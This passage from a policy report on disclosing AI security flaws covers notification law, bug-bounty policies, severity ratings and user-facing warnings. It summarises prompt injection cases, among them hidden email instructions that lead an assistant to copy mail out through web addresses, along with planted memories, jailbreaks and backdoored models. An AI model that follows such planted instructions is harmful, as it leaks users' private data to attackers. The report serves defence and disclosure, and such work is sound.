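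The Cyber Resilience Act applies because of the app. The provider must send an early warning by 9am on Tuesday and a full notification by 9am on Thursday. Its final report on the exploited flaw is due by 23 December, 14 days after the repair. It must also inform the 200 affected app users in the EU. If other app users were at risk before Wednesday's repair, it may have to warn them too, although no data protection notice would cover them. This duty probably doesn't extend to the 100 people who used only the website.

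The GDPR covers all 300. The provider must notify the data protection authority by 9am on Thursday. A provider with its main EU office in Ireland would normally deal with the Irish authority for users across the EU. The provider must then write to the 240 people with personal accounts, because the exposure of full mailboxes almost certainly creates a high risk. For the 60 work accounts, it must tell the employers, who decide what to do next. If each of the 300 mailboxes held messages from 200 different people, up to 60,000 correspondents would also have had data exposed. A public announcement may be the only practical way to notify most of them. The UK's version of the GDPR gives the 80 British users the same protection.

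The AI Act adds little for users. A provider that signed the code of practice would report the leak to the AI Office by 22 December if the model has systemic risk and the leak counts as a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. The Act's high-risk rules don't apply to an ordinary email assistant, and would not be in force anyway.

In the United States, 500 leaked mailboxes fall far short of a critical safety incident under SB 53, and the RAISE Act is not yet in effect. The 120 American users therefore depend on state breach laws, so the provider has to find out what was in each mailbox. Even when the same attacker has both inboxes, a Californian whose inbox contained laboratory results should get a notice by 6 January, while one whose inbox contained only private letters might get none.

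Suppose instead that a researcher finds the flaw first and shows the provider the attack on her own test account, and the provider fixes the flaw before anyone else exploits it. No personal data has leaked and no malicious actor has exploited the flaw, so in December 2026 none of these laws would require the provider to tell its users that their mailboxes had been open to anyone who could send them an email.

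## Which attacks providers should report

When only a researcher has exploited a flaw, the law mostly lets the provider decide whether to tell users. Providers' published policies mainly cover the earlier step of deciding which reports to accept from researchers. They are still useful because they show what each company regards as a flaw.

### What providers accept from researchers

For a study at the USENIX Security 2026 conference, Piao and two colleagues at the University of Edinburgh examined 264 companies with substantial AI products, drawn from lists by Gartner, a market research firm. They looked for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms, and through search engines.

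They found policies at 168 companies. The other 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting a flaw, not even an email address. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws. The researchers counted how often those policies accepted or excluded each kind of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
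| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations (answers the model makes up) | 1 | 6 |

Only about 5% of the companies mentioned prompt injection, and fewer than 3% mentioned data poisoning. If three of the ten companies that accept prompt injection reports began rejecting them, equal numbers would accept and reject them. The study's record of policy changes stops in August 2025. A company that doesn't mention AI may still repair an AI flaw, as the coding-tool company Cursor did when an injection let attackers run their own code.

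The pattern is still plausible. Companies more readily accept reports of familiar harms, such as a stranger reading a customer's data, than reports of ways to manipulate a model.

A provider can accept a report without telling users. Anthropic, Google and GitHub paid Guan, yet none had alerted users by the time he published. Piao's team sorted the policies' contents under 15 headings, including rewards, response times and legal protection for researchers, but none of the headings is specifically about notifying users.

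The size of a reward is also a poor guide to which attacks providers should report. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a "universal" jailbreak that could expose weaknesses in high-risk areas. It paid Guan $100 for a flaw that exposed its customers' credentials. The two payments served different purposes, and a jailbreak that helps somebody build a weapon could do far more damage, but the credential flaw was the one customers needed a warning about.

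### The reasons for turning reports away

Google excludes jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session. That is a good reason not to send everyone a security notice, since the user is the attacker, but it doesn't apply to indirect prompt injection.

Eight companies in the study excluded reports that showed too little impact. Companies need some such filter, or staff would spend too much time on odd but harmless answers. But a company can judge impact too quickly, as xAI did with Rehberger's report of a leak that volunteers had reproduced.

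Five companies excluded flaws that researchers could not reproduce consistently. This rule suits ordinary software, where the same input usually gives the same result, but an attack on a language model can fail nine times and succeed the tenth. If an injection works 5% of the time and an engineer tries it ten times, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the engineer will probably conclude that the report is wrong. An attacker who sends the same injection to 10,000 vulnerable assistants can still expect about 500 successes. It would be better for providers to ask researchers how many attempts they made and how many succeeded, then make enough attempts of their own to check those figures.

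Seven companies called the behaviour expected, and four considered the risk low. GitHub's policy describes accepting a low risk as "a security/usability trade-off". Every product involves such trade-offs, and GitHub may have judged this one correctly. But its customers bear some of the risk, and they can't decide whether they agree with the trade-off if nobody has told them about it.

Two companies said that some flaws can't be patched. OpenAI gives this as a reason for excluding problems with a model's behaviour from its bug bounty, and bounties may well be better suited to defects with a definite repair. But providers should still tell users about flaws they can't patch, since users need a warning most when no repair is coming. In an earlier policy brief, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) predicted slower, imperfect repairs and a shift of responsibility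 from vendors to users. Users can't take on that responsibility unless providers tell them what the problem is.

### Proposals for better reporting

The software industry usually uses coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes it after the company has had time to fix it. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) argues that this process has worked well for software but faces particular difficulties with machine learning.

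*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known proposal for adapting it. Its 34 authors come from security, law, machine learning and policy. They want providers to accept reports of a broad range of flaws and to promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. A workshop version of the paper also proposes a standard report form that staff can sort quickly, and coordination centres for flaws that affect many providers at once.

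Adversa AI tried encrypted instructions on both Grok and Gemini but reported them only to xAI. A coordination centre could have passed the report to both companies so that each could work out what the method could do in its own product.

Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes FLARE-AI, a system that can pass reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, the university's long-established centre for coordinating software disclosures. Specialists there review each report and, if it warrants disclosure, arrange it with the developers and with companies that build on their products. This should help reports reach somebody who can act on them, but it doesn't settle what users are told afterwards.

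### How Microsoft and Google rate AI flaws

Microsoft (2023) announced a severity classification for AI flaws to give outside researchers and its own engineers shared terms for discussing them. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as "critical" if an attacker can steal another user's data, or take privileged actions as that user, without the user doing anything. If the user has to do something, such as click a link, the rating is "important". If the attack only changes what the model writes, Microsoft treats it as a content issue and assesses it separately.

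Poisoning is rated critical if the poisoned model makes decisions that affect other users or produces content for them, and low if only the attacker sees the results.

EchoLeak fits the critical category. The Grok leak would probably be one level lower, because the user had to ask for a summary. The difference helps an engineer decide what to repair first, but it matters little to the user, who was using the product normally. The planted supplier in the café owner's case might get no security rating, because the attack mainly changes a recommendation, even though it costs her money.

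A March 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* covered prompt injections that the victim couldn't see and that changed the victim's account or belongings. It covered poisoning and backdoors only where a model's output changed a victim's account or data. Rewards depended on the attack's impact and probability. Impact included loss of privacy, loss of money and the number of people at risk. Probability depended on what the attacker needed beforehand and whether the victim was likely to notice.

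Both schemes help a company decide which flaws to fix first, but a rating alone isn't enough to tell whether it should notify anyone. A critical flaw that the provider closed within an hour may require no action from users, while a planted memory with no security rating may stay in an account for years.

### Whether a weakness of every model can be a reportable flaw

Every current language model is vulnerable to prompt injection to some degree, so a provider could argue that a successful injection results from the technology itself and not from a flaw in its product.

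NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that in most cases a CVE identifier belongs to the application around a model, which gives the model access to data and tools. NVIDIA asks whether an identifier for a model would help users find and fix a problem in that particular model, or would only restate that all models are open to a certain kind of attack. It allows one possible exception, for a model with a deliberately planted backdoor, because people can track the specific poisoned version.

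This is a good argument against a catalogue entry for "language models can be fooled", but it doesn't excuse the companies behind Copilot or Grok, because those products are applications. Under NVIDIA's reasoning, a particular route from an email to a leaked file should get an identifier.

Some companies already report attack routes this way. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a companion to the CVE list, catalogues types of weakness instead of individual flaws, and it has an entry for prompt injection. GCVE's *CWE-1427* lists a GitLab flaw under that entry, with the affected versions. The flaw let an attacker use an injection to extract the contents of a private issue, GitLab's term for a work item or bug report. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes an August 2026 record for a set of agent tools from Amazon, in which a crafted prompt could bypass the step where a person gives consent.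 The recommended fix is to upgrade to version 0.8.5, and neither record presents prompt injection in general as solved.

The CVE Program has been drafting a playbook on when AI flaws, including prompt injections, should get an identifier. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) describe the draft and record the working group's view that most problems arise in applications. *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran, reports an early conclusion that injections that only get past a detector generally should not qualify, while those that expose personal data can. The working group does not appear to have published a final version.

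The larger gap is in hosted services. OpenAI's policy (2025) is to generally assign CVE identifiers to flaws in software it distributes, but not to flaws on its own servers. A flaw like EchoLeak, which received a CVE record from Microsoft, would therefore usually not get one if it were found in ChatGPT. The policy also excludes flaws found through OpenAI's normal internal security work, such as attacks discovered by its automated testing. OpenAI could still announce either kind of flaw in another way, but the policy does not commit it to doing so.

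### A threshold for telling users

The threshold below is this report's own construction, assembled from the policies above and the cases in earlier sections. No provider or regulator has adopted it. A provider would ask five questions about each attack:

1. Could the attacker read or change a user's data or saved settings, spend their money, or act through their accounts?
2. Does the attack work during ordinary use, without a mistake by the user?
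3. Has anybody used it on real people, or demonstrated it reliably?
4. Does the effect outlast the repair?
5. Can users, or the organisations they work for, do anything to reduce the harm?

The question about data, money and accounts follows Microsoft's and Google's rules and adds saved settings to cover planted memories. It excludes attacks that only make a summary wrong. But if an agent then books the hotel by itself, the attacker has spent the user's money, so the answer becomes yes.

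A "mistake" needs a narrow meaning, or a provider could blame users for almost anything. Opening an email, clicking a summary button or asking about a web page is ordinary use. Approving a payment after the screen has correctly shown the amount and recipient is a mistake, though an understandable one.

A demonstration is reliable if the provider or a second researcher has reproduced it on the current product, with its usual safeguards, and recorded the number of attempts. There is no minimum success rate, because attackers can make up for a low rate by repeating the attack or targeting many people.

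The answers lead to different kinds of report:

| Report | When the provider issues it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate notice | Attackers have used the attack to reach users' data, money, settings or accounts. Or the attack is reliable, works in ordinary use and users can protect themselves, but the provider has no effective repair and either the details are public or 90 days have passed since the first report | The people affected, or everyone who can protect themselves |
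| Public advisory | The attack exposes any of those things, works in ordinary use, and somebody has used or reliably demonstrated it. The advisory appears when a full or partial repair is in place | Everyone, through a public page and, where possible, a CVE record |
| Periodic total | All other confirmed attacks, together with counts of the notices and advisories | Everyone, every three months |

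If an attack still affects users after the provider fixes the flaw, as with a stolen key or a false memory, the provider should contact those users directly as well as publish a public advisory.

The 90 days start when the provider receives the report. If they started when the provider accepted it, a company could gain time by doubting the report, and GitHub did at first dismiss Guan's. Ninety days is a rough figure, based on the deadline many researchers already use.

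### Whether an early warning helps attackers

If a provider warns users about a flaw before fixing it, attackers also learn where to look. Under its policy, OpenAI keeps reports confidential until the flaw is fixed or sufficiently mitigated, and asks researchers to do the same. The danger of an early warning depends on how many attackers already know about the flaw and how many users would act on the warning.

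Suppose attackers reach A vulnerable users a week if the provider stays silent, and would reach B a week if it issued a warning. Suppose also that a share c of users protect themselves after the warning, and that attackers are as likely to target them as anyone else. The warning reduces the number of victims if:

B × (1 − c) < A

If 20% of users act on a warning, it helps as long as it increases attacks by less than a quarter. If 80% act, it helps as long as attacks grow to less than five times their previous number. An 80% response might be possible when the warning goes to a few administrators who can each switch off a feature for a whole company. But if no attacker knows about the flaw, there are no attacks to prevent, so a warning that attracts even one attacker does more harm than good unless every user acts on it.

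Silence is therefore the right choice for a newly reported flaw that nobody seems to be using. It becomes harder to defend once attackers have used the flaw or a researcher has published it. The 90-day limit covers cases where the provider doesn't know whether attackers are using the flaw, since the longer it stays open, the more likely it is that somebody else has found it. A provider can avoid choosing between silence and disclosure by switching off the vulnerable feature until the flaw is fixed, which protects every user, including those who wouldn't read a notice.

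Nobody appears to have measured how much a short warning helps attackers of AI products. The closest evidence concerns a different kind of openness, that of language models whose weights, training data and training process are all public. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on these models in *Can Open Be Too Open?* and found that openness has helped defenders, because much of what researchers know about attacks on closed models came from studying open ones. An open training process also makes it easier to identify who is responsible for an insecure component, which can speed up incident response.

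They also found that openness helps attackers. Attacks designed with access to a model's weights tend to work better and sometimes transfer to other models, and an attacker who knows how a filter works can get past it more easily. For jailbreaks and prompt injections together, Zingg and colleagues conclude that openness currently favours the attacker. Repairing a model is slow and expensive, and an attacker can keep using an old copy of an open model after the developer improves it.

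The old-copy argument is much stronger for jailbreaks than for attacks on users. Someone who wants forbidden instructions can run the vulnerable copy themselves, but stealing a stranger's email requires the stranger's assistant to be vulnerable. That attack stops working when the provider repairs the service or the stranger disconnects the inbox. The finding about filters, however, applies directly to security notices. A warning issued before a repair should name the product, the feature and the safe alternative, but leave out the wording of the attack and the reason the filter missed it. For example, "Do not ask Grok to summarise unfamiliar pages in a chat that contains private information" would have helped attackers very little.

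### The threshold applied to the earlier cases

| Case | Data, money, settings or accounts? | Ordinary use? | Used or demonstrated? | Outlasts the repair? | Can users act? | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text changes a hotel summary | No | Yes | Demonstrated | No | Only by reading the reviews | Periodic total |
| EchoLeak | Yes | Yes | Demonstrated | Only if data leaked | Administrators can restrict Copilot | Notice to administrators in April 2025, then an advisory in May |
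| Comment and Control, Anthropic and Google tools | Yes | Yes | Demonstrated | Yes, if keys leaked | Yes | Advisory with the first partial repair |
| Comment and Control, GitHub's Copilot Agent | Yes | Yes, once a developer assigns the post | Demonstrated | Yes, if keys leaked | Yes | Immediate notice by April 2026, when Guan published |
| Hugging Face flaw in Claude Code | Yes | Yes | Demonstrated | Only if data leaked | Install the update | Advisory, as Anthropic issued |
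| Grok leak | Yes | Yes | Demonstrated | Only if data leaked | Start a new chat or avoid the feature | Immediate notice on 20 August 2026 |
| Memories planted by summary buttons | Yes | Yes | Used, with unknown success | Yes | Delete the memory | Immediate notice to each affected account |
| The mailbox flaw that only a researcher exploited | Yes | Yes | Demonstrated | No | Nothing left to do | Advisory after the repair |
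| A user jailbreaks a chatbot | No | Not applicable | Demonstrated | No | Not applicable | Periodic total |

EchoLeak is the hardest case to decide. About four months passed between its discovery and Microsoft's repair, so a 150-day limit would have allowed Microsoft to stay silent until May. Microsoft also says that nobody exploited the flaw, in which case an early warning might only have drawn attention to it. The argument for a notice in April is that administrators can act for thousands of employees at once, and Microsoft could have told them to restrict Copilot's access to outside email without explaining why the attack worked. Either way, customers should have received the advisory in May, not June.

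The Grok case is easier. The 90 days would have ended on 1 September, but Adversa AI published the flaw on 20 August. After that, any attacker could read about it, so xAI's silence only kept it from users who had missed the news.

If a user's account contains a memory that was planted through one of the links, the provider should tell the user, even if it doesn't yet know how often the buttons work in general. The provider can check for these memories if it has recorded each memory's source.

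In the version where attackers used the mailbox flaw against 500 people, the provider would write to all of them. That includes the people who used only the website and the Americans whose inboxes contained nothing that a state breach law covers.

Poisoned models need an exception. A backdoor might expose no data and spend no money, yet still make a medical assistant recommend the wrong drug whenever a certain brand name appears. Under the first question, it would be reported in a quarterly total. But users can't notice or avoid a backdoor themselves, and customers can stop using a poisoned version once they know which one it is. Providers should therefore issue at least an advisory for any confirmed backdoor in a released model, identifying the version but withholding the trigger while publishing it would put people at risk. The advisory matters even more for downloaded models because, as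 Zingg and colleagues point out, developers have no established way to send repairs to those copies, and the people running them may never hear of an update.

The 250-document experiment would not lead to a notice, since nobody used the poisoned research models as a product. A provider would include the Pravda network's false claims in its totals unless it traced them to a backdoor. The threshold is designed for attacks on a user's data, money, settings and accounts, and it does little for someone who believes a false answer.

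### Keeping notices rare enough to read

People who receive security notices every week will soon stop reading them, and notices can accumulate quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that the CVE list grew by an average of 174 records a day in early 2026, up from 132 a day in 2025. Jerry Gamblin, who tracks these figures, forecast about 70,000 new records for 2026.

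Ordinary users don't read that list and don't need to. At a forum held by the CVE Program (2026), Gamblin argued that only a small fraction of published flaws call for urgent action, and another speaker pointed out that a CVE record identifies a flaw but not its priority. Security staff sort the records with software that ordinary users don't have, so the provider has to do the sorting before it contacts users.

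The threshold does this by determining where each report goes. Advisories go to a public page and the databases that security staff already monitor. Immediate notices go to people's inboxes or appear in the product, and only for people who were affected or can still protect themselves. In the cases above, someone who used Grok every day would have received one notice. A café owner would have received one only if her own account contained a planted memory. The true number would be higher because these are only the cases that became public, but if a provider often had to send urgent notices, its product would be a bigger problem than the notices.

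A strict threshold also gives providers an easy way to say nothing, since they answer the questions themselves. A company could decide that every attack required a mistake by the user, or that no demonstration was reliable. The periodic totals are partly a check on this. An invented example shows what one might contain:

| Prompt injection reports, July to September | Number |
|---|---|
| Received from outside researchers | 60 |
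| Confirmed | 18 |
| Confirmed and repaired | 13 |
| Confirmed and still open after 90 days | 2 |
| Closed because the provider saw no practical impact | 25 |
| Attacks known to have reached real users | 1 |
| Immediate notices and advisories issued | 9 |

Nothing here would help an attacker. A journalist could ask why 18 confirmed flaws led to only nine notices and advisories, and a researcher whose report was among the 25 could take it to CERT/CC for a second opinion. These counts are less useful for comparing companies, because a provider that pays well for reports will receive more of them and may look worse than one that nobody tests.

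## Writing a security notice that non-specialists can use

A security notice can reach the right people on time and still fail because they click past it, misread it or can't follow its instructions. Most of the evidence on what works comes from web browsers, which showed people millions of security warnings long before AI assistants existed. Studies of people using AI agents are few and recent, and several are very small.

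### What browser warnings can teach

People heed some warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded how users responded to 25.4 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked past 9% to 23% of warnings about malicious software and phishing, depending on the browser and the type of warning. When the browser warned that a supposedly private connection might not be private, they clicked past 33.0% of warnings in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

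Google then tried to improve Chrome's connection warning. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes how the team replaced technical terms with simple language, made the safe button bright blue, and moved the option to continue behind a link marked "Advanced". They tested the new text and design on users of pre-release versions of Chrome and recorded more than 4,000 responses to each version of the warning.

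| Version of the warning | Share of responses that heeded it |
|---|---|
| Old text, old design | 30.9% |
| New text, old design | 32.1% |
| New text, new design in grey | 58.3% |
| New text, new design in yellow | 53.3% |

Nearly all of the difference came from the design. The team also collected 7,537 answers to one-question surveys about the text, and people still understood very little. One question offered two possible results of ignoring the warning while checking email. With the new text, 49.2% chose correctly, about the rate expected from guessing, compared with 37.7% for the old text. Another question asked what a hacker might see if someone ignored the warning on a bank's website. Only 18% correctly chose bank statements, while 65% chose "all of the above", which included documents on their own computer.

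People therefore acted more safely without understanding the danger much better. This suggests making an assistant's safer setting the easiest to choose, so users are better protected even if they misread the explanation.

The size of Chrome's improvement may not carry over to AI assistants, though. A browser warning interrupts someone who is about to open a particular page, and they can avoid the danger by leaving. Someone connecting an assistant to their email is accepting the risk of an attack that may arrive in a message months later, and if they refuse, they lose the feature they wanted.

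Repetition weakens warnings too. In *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) found that people heeded warnings substantially less over three weeks, though the decline was slower when the warnings changed appearance. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments on how people who are used to ordinary notifications start to tune out security warnings as well. Making the warnings look or work differently reduced the effect. An assistant that notifies users of every finished task should therefore make its warning about a leak look different from those notifications.

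Labels that only provide information may have little effect. Felt and colleagues included a clear recommendation partly because earlier research had found that people don't always choose healthier products after reading nutrition labels. Choosing food is very different from connecting an inbox, but OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" label could have the same weakness because it states a risk without recommending what to do.

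### How people supervise agents

The study closest to prompt injection tested people whose agents were already compromised. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants three tasks each, drawn from nine. One agent leaked private information in an email reply and then deleted the reply. Another ranked job applicants according to a hidden note in a CV. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual.

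Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning. With a single notice at the start, 8.6% noticed something wrong, compared with 20% with a reminder beside every answer and 25% with an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious. Fewer could describe what had gone wrong, from 2.7% with the single notice to 17.2% with the interrupting alert.

The alert helped most when people could easily check the agent's work. On a web search task, 50% of people who saw the alert noticed a problem, compared with 9.8% of those who saw the single notice. On the email task, the figures were 15% and 9.3%. The alert percentages are consistent with groups of about 20 people per task. If so, three people noticed the email attack with the alert, and about two would have noticed it with the single notice.

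The warnings could also backfire. People who missed the attack often trusted the agent more after seeing reminders or alerts, because they took the messages as signs of a careful system.

Every participant in the study saw a warning, so it cannot show whether the single notice was better than nothing. The three groups have about 100 people each in the text, but 183, 60 and 60 in the tables. A real product would also have to detect the suspicious output before it could interrupt anyone, and an attack that fools the model may also get past the detector.

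Still, a notice shown when somebody connects their email most closely resembles the weakest warning in the study. Providers shouldn't expect it to help users recognise an attack weeks later. It is more likely to get users to change a setting while they are still looking at the screen.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions. Another group wrote rules in advance and blocked only about 40%, mostly because they chose "ask" for nearly everything and then said yes. Participants reported a strong sense of control under every design, so that feeling is a poor measure of users' actual control.

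Yan's study involved no attacker, and some approvals may have been sensible, such as letting the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which most people did. But about a third of those who approved every action also let it read private messages it did not need.

Other studies help explain why people approve so many requests. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 agent users said they pressed "Always Allow" just to dismiss requests, and only three read the requests carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviewed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31, the approval request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They advise developers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since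 the user may just be tired.

Li and colleagues found that non-specialists did slightly better than technical experts. With the single notice, 9.6% of non-specialists noticed something wrong, compared with 6.8% of experts. Programmers may therefore need a notice written for non-specialists just as much as non-specialists do.

### OpenAI's explanation for users

A security notice could build on OpenAI's plain-language *Understanding prompt injections* (2025). It gives two examples that readers can picture without knowing how a language model works. In one, a hidden instruction makes an assistant recommend the wrong flat. In the other, a user asks an agent to answer overnight emails, and the agent sends the user's bank statements to an attacker.

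OpenAI's advice varies in how easily an ordinary person could follow it.

| OpenAI's advice | Could an ordinary user follow it? |
|---|---|
| Limit the agent's access, for example by using logged-out mode | Yes, for holiday research. An agent that answers email has to be logged in |
| Check each confirmation carefully | Partly. A user can check a recipient or a price, but a theft may not trigger a confirmation |
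| Watch the agent on sensitive sites, such as a bank's | They can watch, but may not recognise an attack |
| Give explicit instructions | Yes, though OpenAI gives an example of a bad instruction and none of a good one |
| Follow updates from OpenAI and other trusted sources | Hard to do without knowing which updates matter or where an urgent one would appear |

OpenAI warns against telling an agent to "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". A safer request might be "List the unread emails from my sister. Do not reply to them." An agent with access to the whole inbox could still come across a malicious message, and OpenAI acknowledges that specific instructions make attacks harder but don't prevent them.

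The biggest omission is advice on what to do after an attack. A reader who suspects that their assistant has already sent someone their bank statements will find no instructions for checking what it sent, no advice to call the bank, and no contact for reporting the problem. OpenAI also gives no attack success rates in this text and does not mention data poisoning. It calls prompt injection a hard, open problem here, but about six weeks later, in a different post, it said more bluntly that the problem will probably never be fully solved.

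A shorter, undated version from OpenAI omits the advice to watch the agent, which is probably an improvement because people in Li and colleagues' study rarely noticed attacks. It also omits a statement that OpenAI had not yet seen many attackers adopt the technique. Such a statement goes out of date quickly, but with a date it would give readers some idea of how common the attacks are.

### A notice for connecting email

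The two notices below are for Odwin, an invented assistant that reads email and browses the web. The first appears when a user connects an inbox. All figures are invented.

> **A stranger's email could trick Odwin into sharing yours**
>
> Someone can hide instructions in an email or on a web page. If Odwin follows them, it could send your private messages to that person. You might not notice.
>
> **Why this can happen:** Odwin will be able to read your email, including messages from strangers. If you let it open web pages too, it has another way to send information out.
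>
> **What we have done:** Odwin asks you before it sends or deletes an email. It also checks messages for hidden instructions.
>
> **What we can't promise:** Our checks miss some attacks. In September we sent Odwin 1,000 different attack emails, once each, with web pages on. Five made it share private messages. This is not your chance of being attacked this year.
>
> **What to do now:** Choose the folders Odwin needs. Leave out bank, health and work messages. Keep web pages off for email tasks.
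>
> **[Choose folders, web pages off]**
>
> Connect my whole inbox · How we tested Odwin

The heading describes the harm without using the term "prompt injection", because the user doesn't need that term to choose a folder. Felt and colleagues report that Chrome users made half of their decisions about connection warnings within 2.1 seconds. Many people will therefore read only the heading and the button, so those two must be enough to lead them to the safer choice.

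"Choose folders, web pages off" is the only large button. The whole-inbox option remains visible as a plain link, because some people need it and hiding it might send them to a less safe product. This follows Chrome's use of design to recommend a choice, but the provider would have to test whether it works as well for assistants.

How much a notice can help also depends on how the provider builds the product. If Odwin could only connect to a whole inbox, no wording could help a user leave out their bank messages. A provider that can't think of anything useful to put under "What to do now" should probably give users a control before it adds a warning.

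The notice should appear when the user connects an inbox and again if they later give Odwin more access, such as to web pages. If it appeared every morning, people would just learn to dismiss it.

### A notice after a leak

Suppose an attacker gets past Odwin's checks and steals email from 212 accounts. Odwin's provider finds the attack on Monday 8 March 2027 and writes to each affected user the next day.

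> **Odwin sent 14 of your emails to a stranger**
>
> 9 March 2027
>
> **What happened**
>
> On 5 March you received an email with hidden instructions. Odwin followed them and copied 14 of your emails to someone we have not identified. You did nothing wrong.
>
> **What to do now**
>
> 1. Open Odwin and choose **Security**, then **Copied emails**, to see all 14.
> 2. If any of them contains a password or a reset link, change that password on the website it belongs to.
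> 3. If any of them shows bank or card details, call your bank on the number printed on your card.
> 4. Be suspicious of anyone who contacts you and mentions something from these emails.
>
> You do not need to update or delete Odwin, and doing so will not get the emails back.
>
> **Who is affected**
>
> We have found 212 affected accounts, including yours. People who wrote to you may be affected too. If any of the copied emails contains someone else's private news, please tell them.
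>
> **Why this was possible**
>
> Odwin could read your inbox and open web pages during the same task. It put text from your emails into the web addresses it opened.
>
> **What we have done**
>
> On 8 March we stopped Odwin opening web pages while it reads email. We have also told the data protection authority.
>
> **What we don't know**
>
> We don't know whether anyone has used the emails. Our records start on 1 December, so we can't rule out earlier attacks.
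>
> **Contact us**
>
> Call [freephone number] from 8am to 8pm, or choose **Security**, then **Talk to us**. We will never ask for your password.

The instructions come near the top because worried readers want them first and some will stop reading after the list. Each step depends on what the stolen emails contain. Following a general instruction to change all passwords would take hours, and many people would give up before reaching the account that mattered.

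Odwin's provider can show the 14 emails only if it recorded what the agent sent. A provider without that record should write, "We can't tell which emails Odwin copied. Please treat every email it could read as copied." This notice is alarming, but it is more useful than the usual "some data may have been accessed", which gives users no reason to check anything.

Scammers will probably copy any notice like this, so the same text should also appear inside the product, where an outsider can't easily fake it. The email version should tell people to open Odwin themselves instead of giving them a login link.

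### Putting a test result into words

"In our tests, 5 of 1,000 attacks succeeded" seems clear, but it could describe very different tests.

| What the testers did | What five successes could mean |
|---|---|
| Sent 1,000 different attack emails once each | 5 of the 1,000 emails worked |
| Sent 100 different attack emails ten times each | Between 1 and 5 of the 100 emails worked |
| Sent 10 different attack emails 100 times each | Between 1 and 5 of the 10 emails worked, so as many as half |

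This is why Odwin's notice includes the words "different" and "once each". An attacker can send more than one email, so the provider should also test repeated attempts and publish the results.

A person's risk for the year depends on how many attack emails they receive, but many readers will take 5 in 1,000 as their own yearly risk. If every attempt independently has a 5 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, someone who receives 20 of these emails has about a 9.5% chance that at least one succeeds. Someone who receives none has no risk from this kind of email.

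Odwin's technical page would have room for a fuller version:

> In September 2026, we sent Odwin 1,000 different attack emails, once each. Five made it share private messages. An attacker who keeps trying has a better chance than this, and new kinds of attack may work more often. We don't know how many people will receive an attack email this year, so we can't tell you your own risk.

When Odwin's provider reports progress, it should keep the same base number. If 20 of 1,000 attacks worked in the previous test, it can write "down from 20 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000". "75% safer" describes the same change, but readers can't tell whether the earlier number was 20 or 800. The claim is also doubtful if attackers sent twice as many emails that year.

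### Why a single security score would mislead

A provider might prefer to give each assistant a single score out of 100, since people find single scores easy to compare. Suppose Odwin's score averages its resistance to three kinds of attack.

| Share of attacks resisted | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks by the user | 90% | 99% |
| Hidden instructions on web pages | 95% | 96% |
| Hidden instructions in email | 97% | 93% |
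| **Combined score** | **94** | **96** |

Odwin's score rises by two points even though the share of email attacks that succeed increases from 3% to 7%. Someone who uses Odwin only for email would see a better score on a product that had become more dangerous for them, because most of the improvement comes from better resistance to jailbreaks, which don't threaten their inbox.

Changing the weights would not solve this, because people use assistants differently. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) argues that prompt injection is a family of attacks whose security properties depend on the user's task and the system around the model, as well as on the injected instruction. It classifies attacks along nine dimensions. A settings screen does not need to show nine scores, but it should show the result for email when a person connects their email.

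An assistant that refused every request would be useless, but it could also score well because it would never leak a message. Yan reports blocked overreach and completed tasks separately because a system can block more unwanted actions simply by blocking more of everything. Odwin's technical page should likewise report how often its checks stop legitimate work, since users will look for a way to turn them off if they stop too much.

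### What to tell users about poisoning

Poisoned training data is harder to explain because the user has no setting to change. Many people may also lack the background to follow the explanation. Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 regular chatbot users in the UK in mid-2024 for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*. Most did not know that providers could use their data to train models, or that they could opt out. Public knowledge may have improved, but a provider shouldn't assume that readers know where a model's training data comes from.

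Mentioning the training opt-out could also confuse readers. Opting out limits what the provider learns from the user's own chats, which is a privacy matter, but it doesn't protect against text that a stranger has planted on the web. Providers should cover the opt-out on a separate page from the explanation of poisoning.

Odwin's general safety page could have a short paragraph like this:

> Odwin learned from a huge amount of text, including web pages that anyone can write. Someone may have planted text there to make Odwin misbehave. We check for this, but no test can rule it out, and you can't check for it yourself. We recommend keeping approvals on for payments and deletions, and confirming important advice with another source.

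This does not belong in the email notice. It would make the notice longer and distract people from a step they can take, choosing their folders.

A confirmed backdoor needs its own notice. If it made Odwin recommend the wrong dose of a medicine, the notice should give the affected dates, name the medicine if the provider can do so safely, and tell people to check any advice Odwin gave them about that medicine with a pharmacist.

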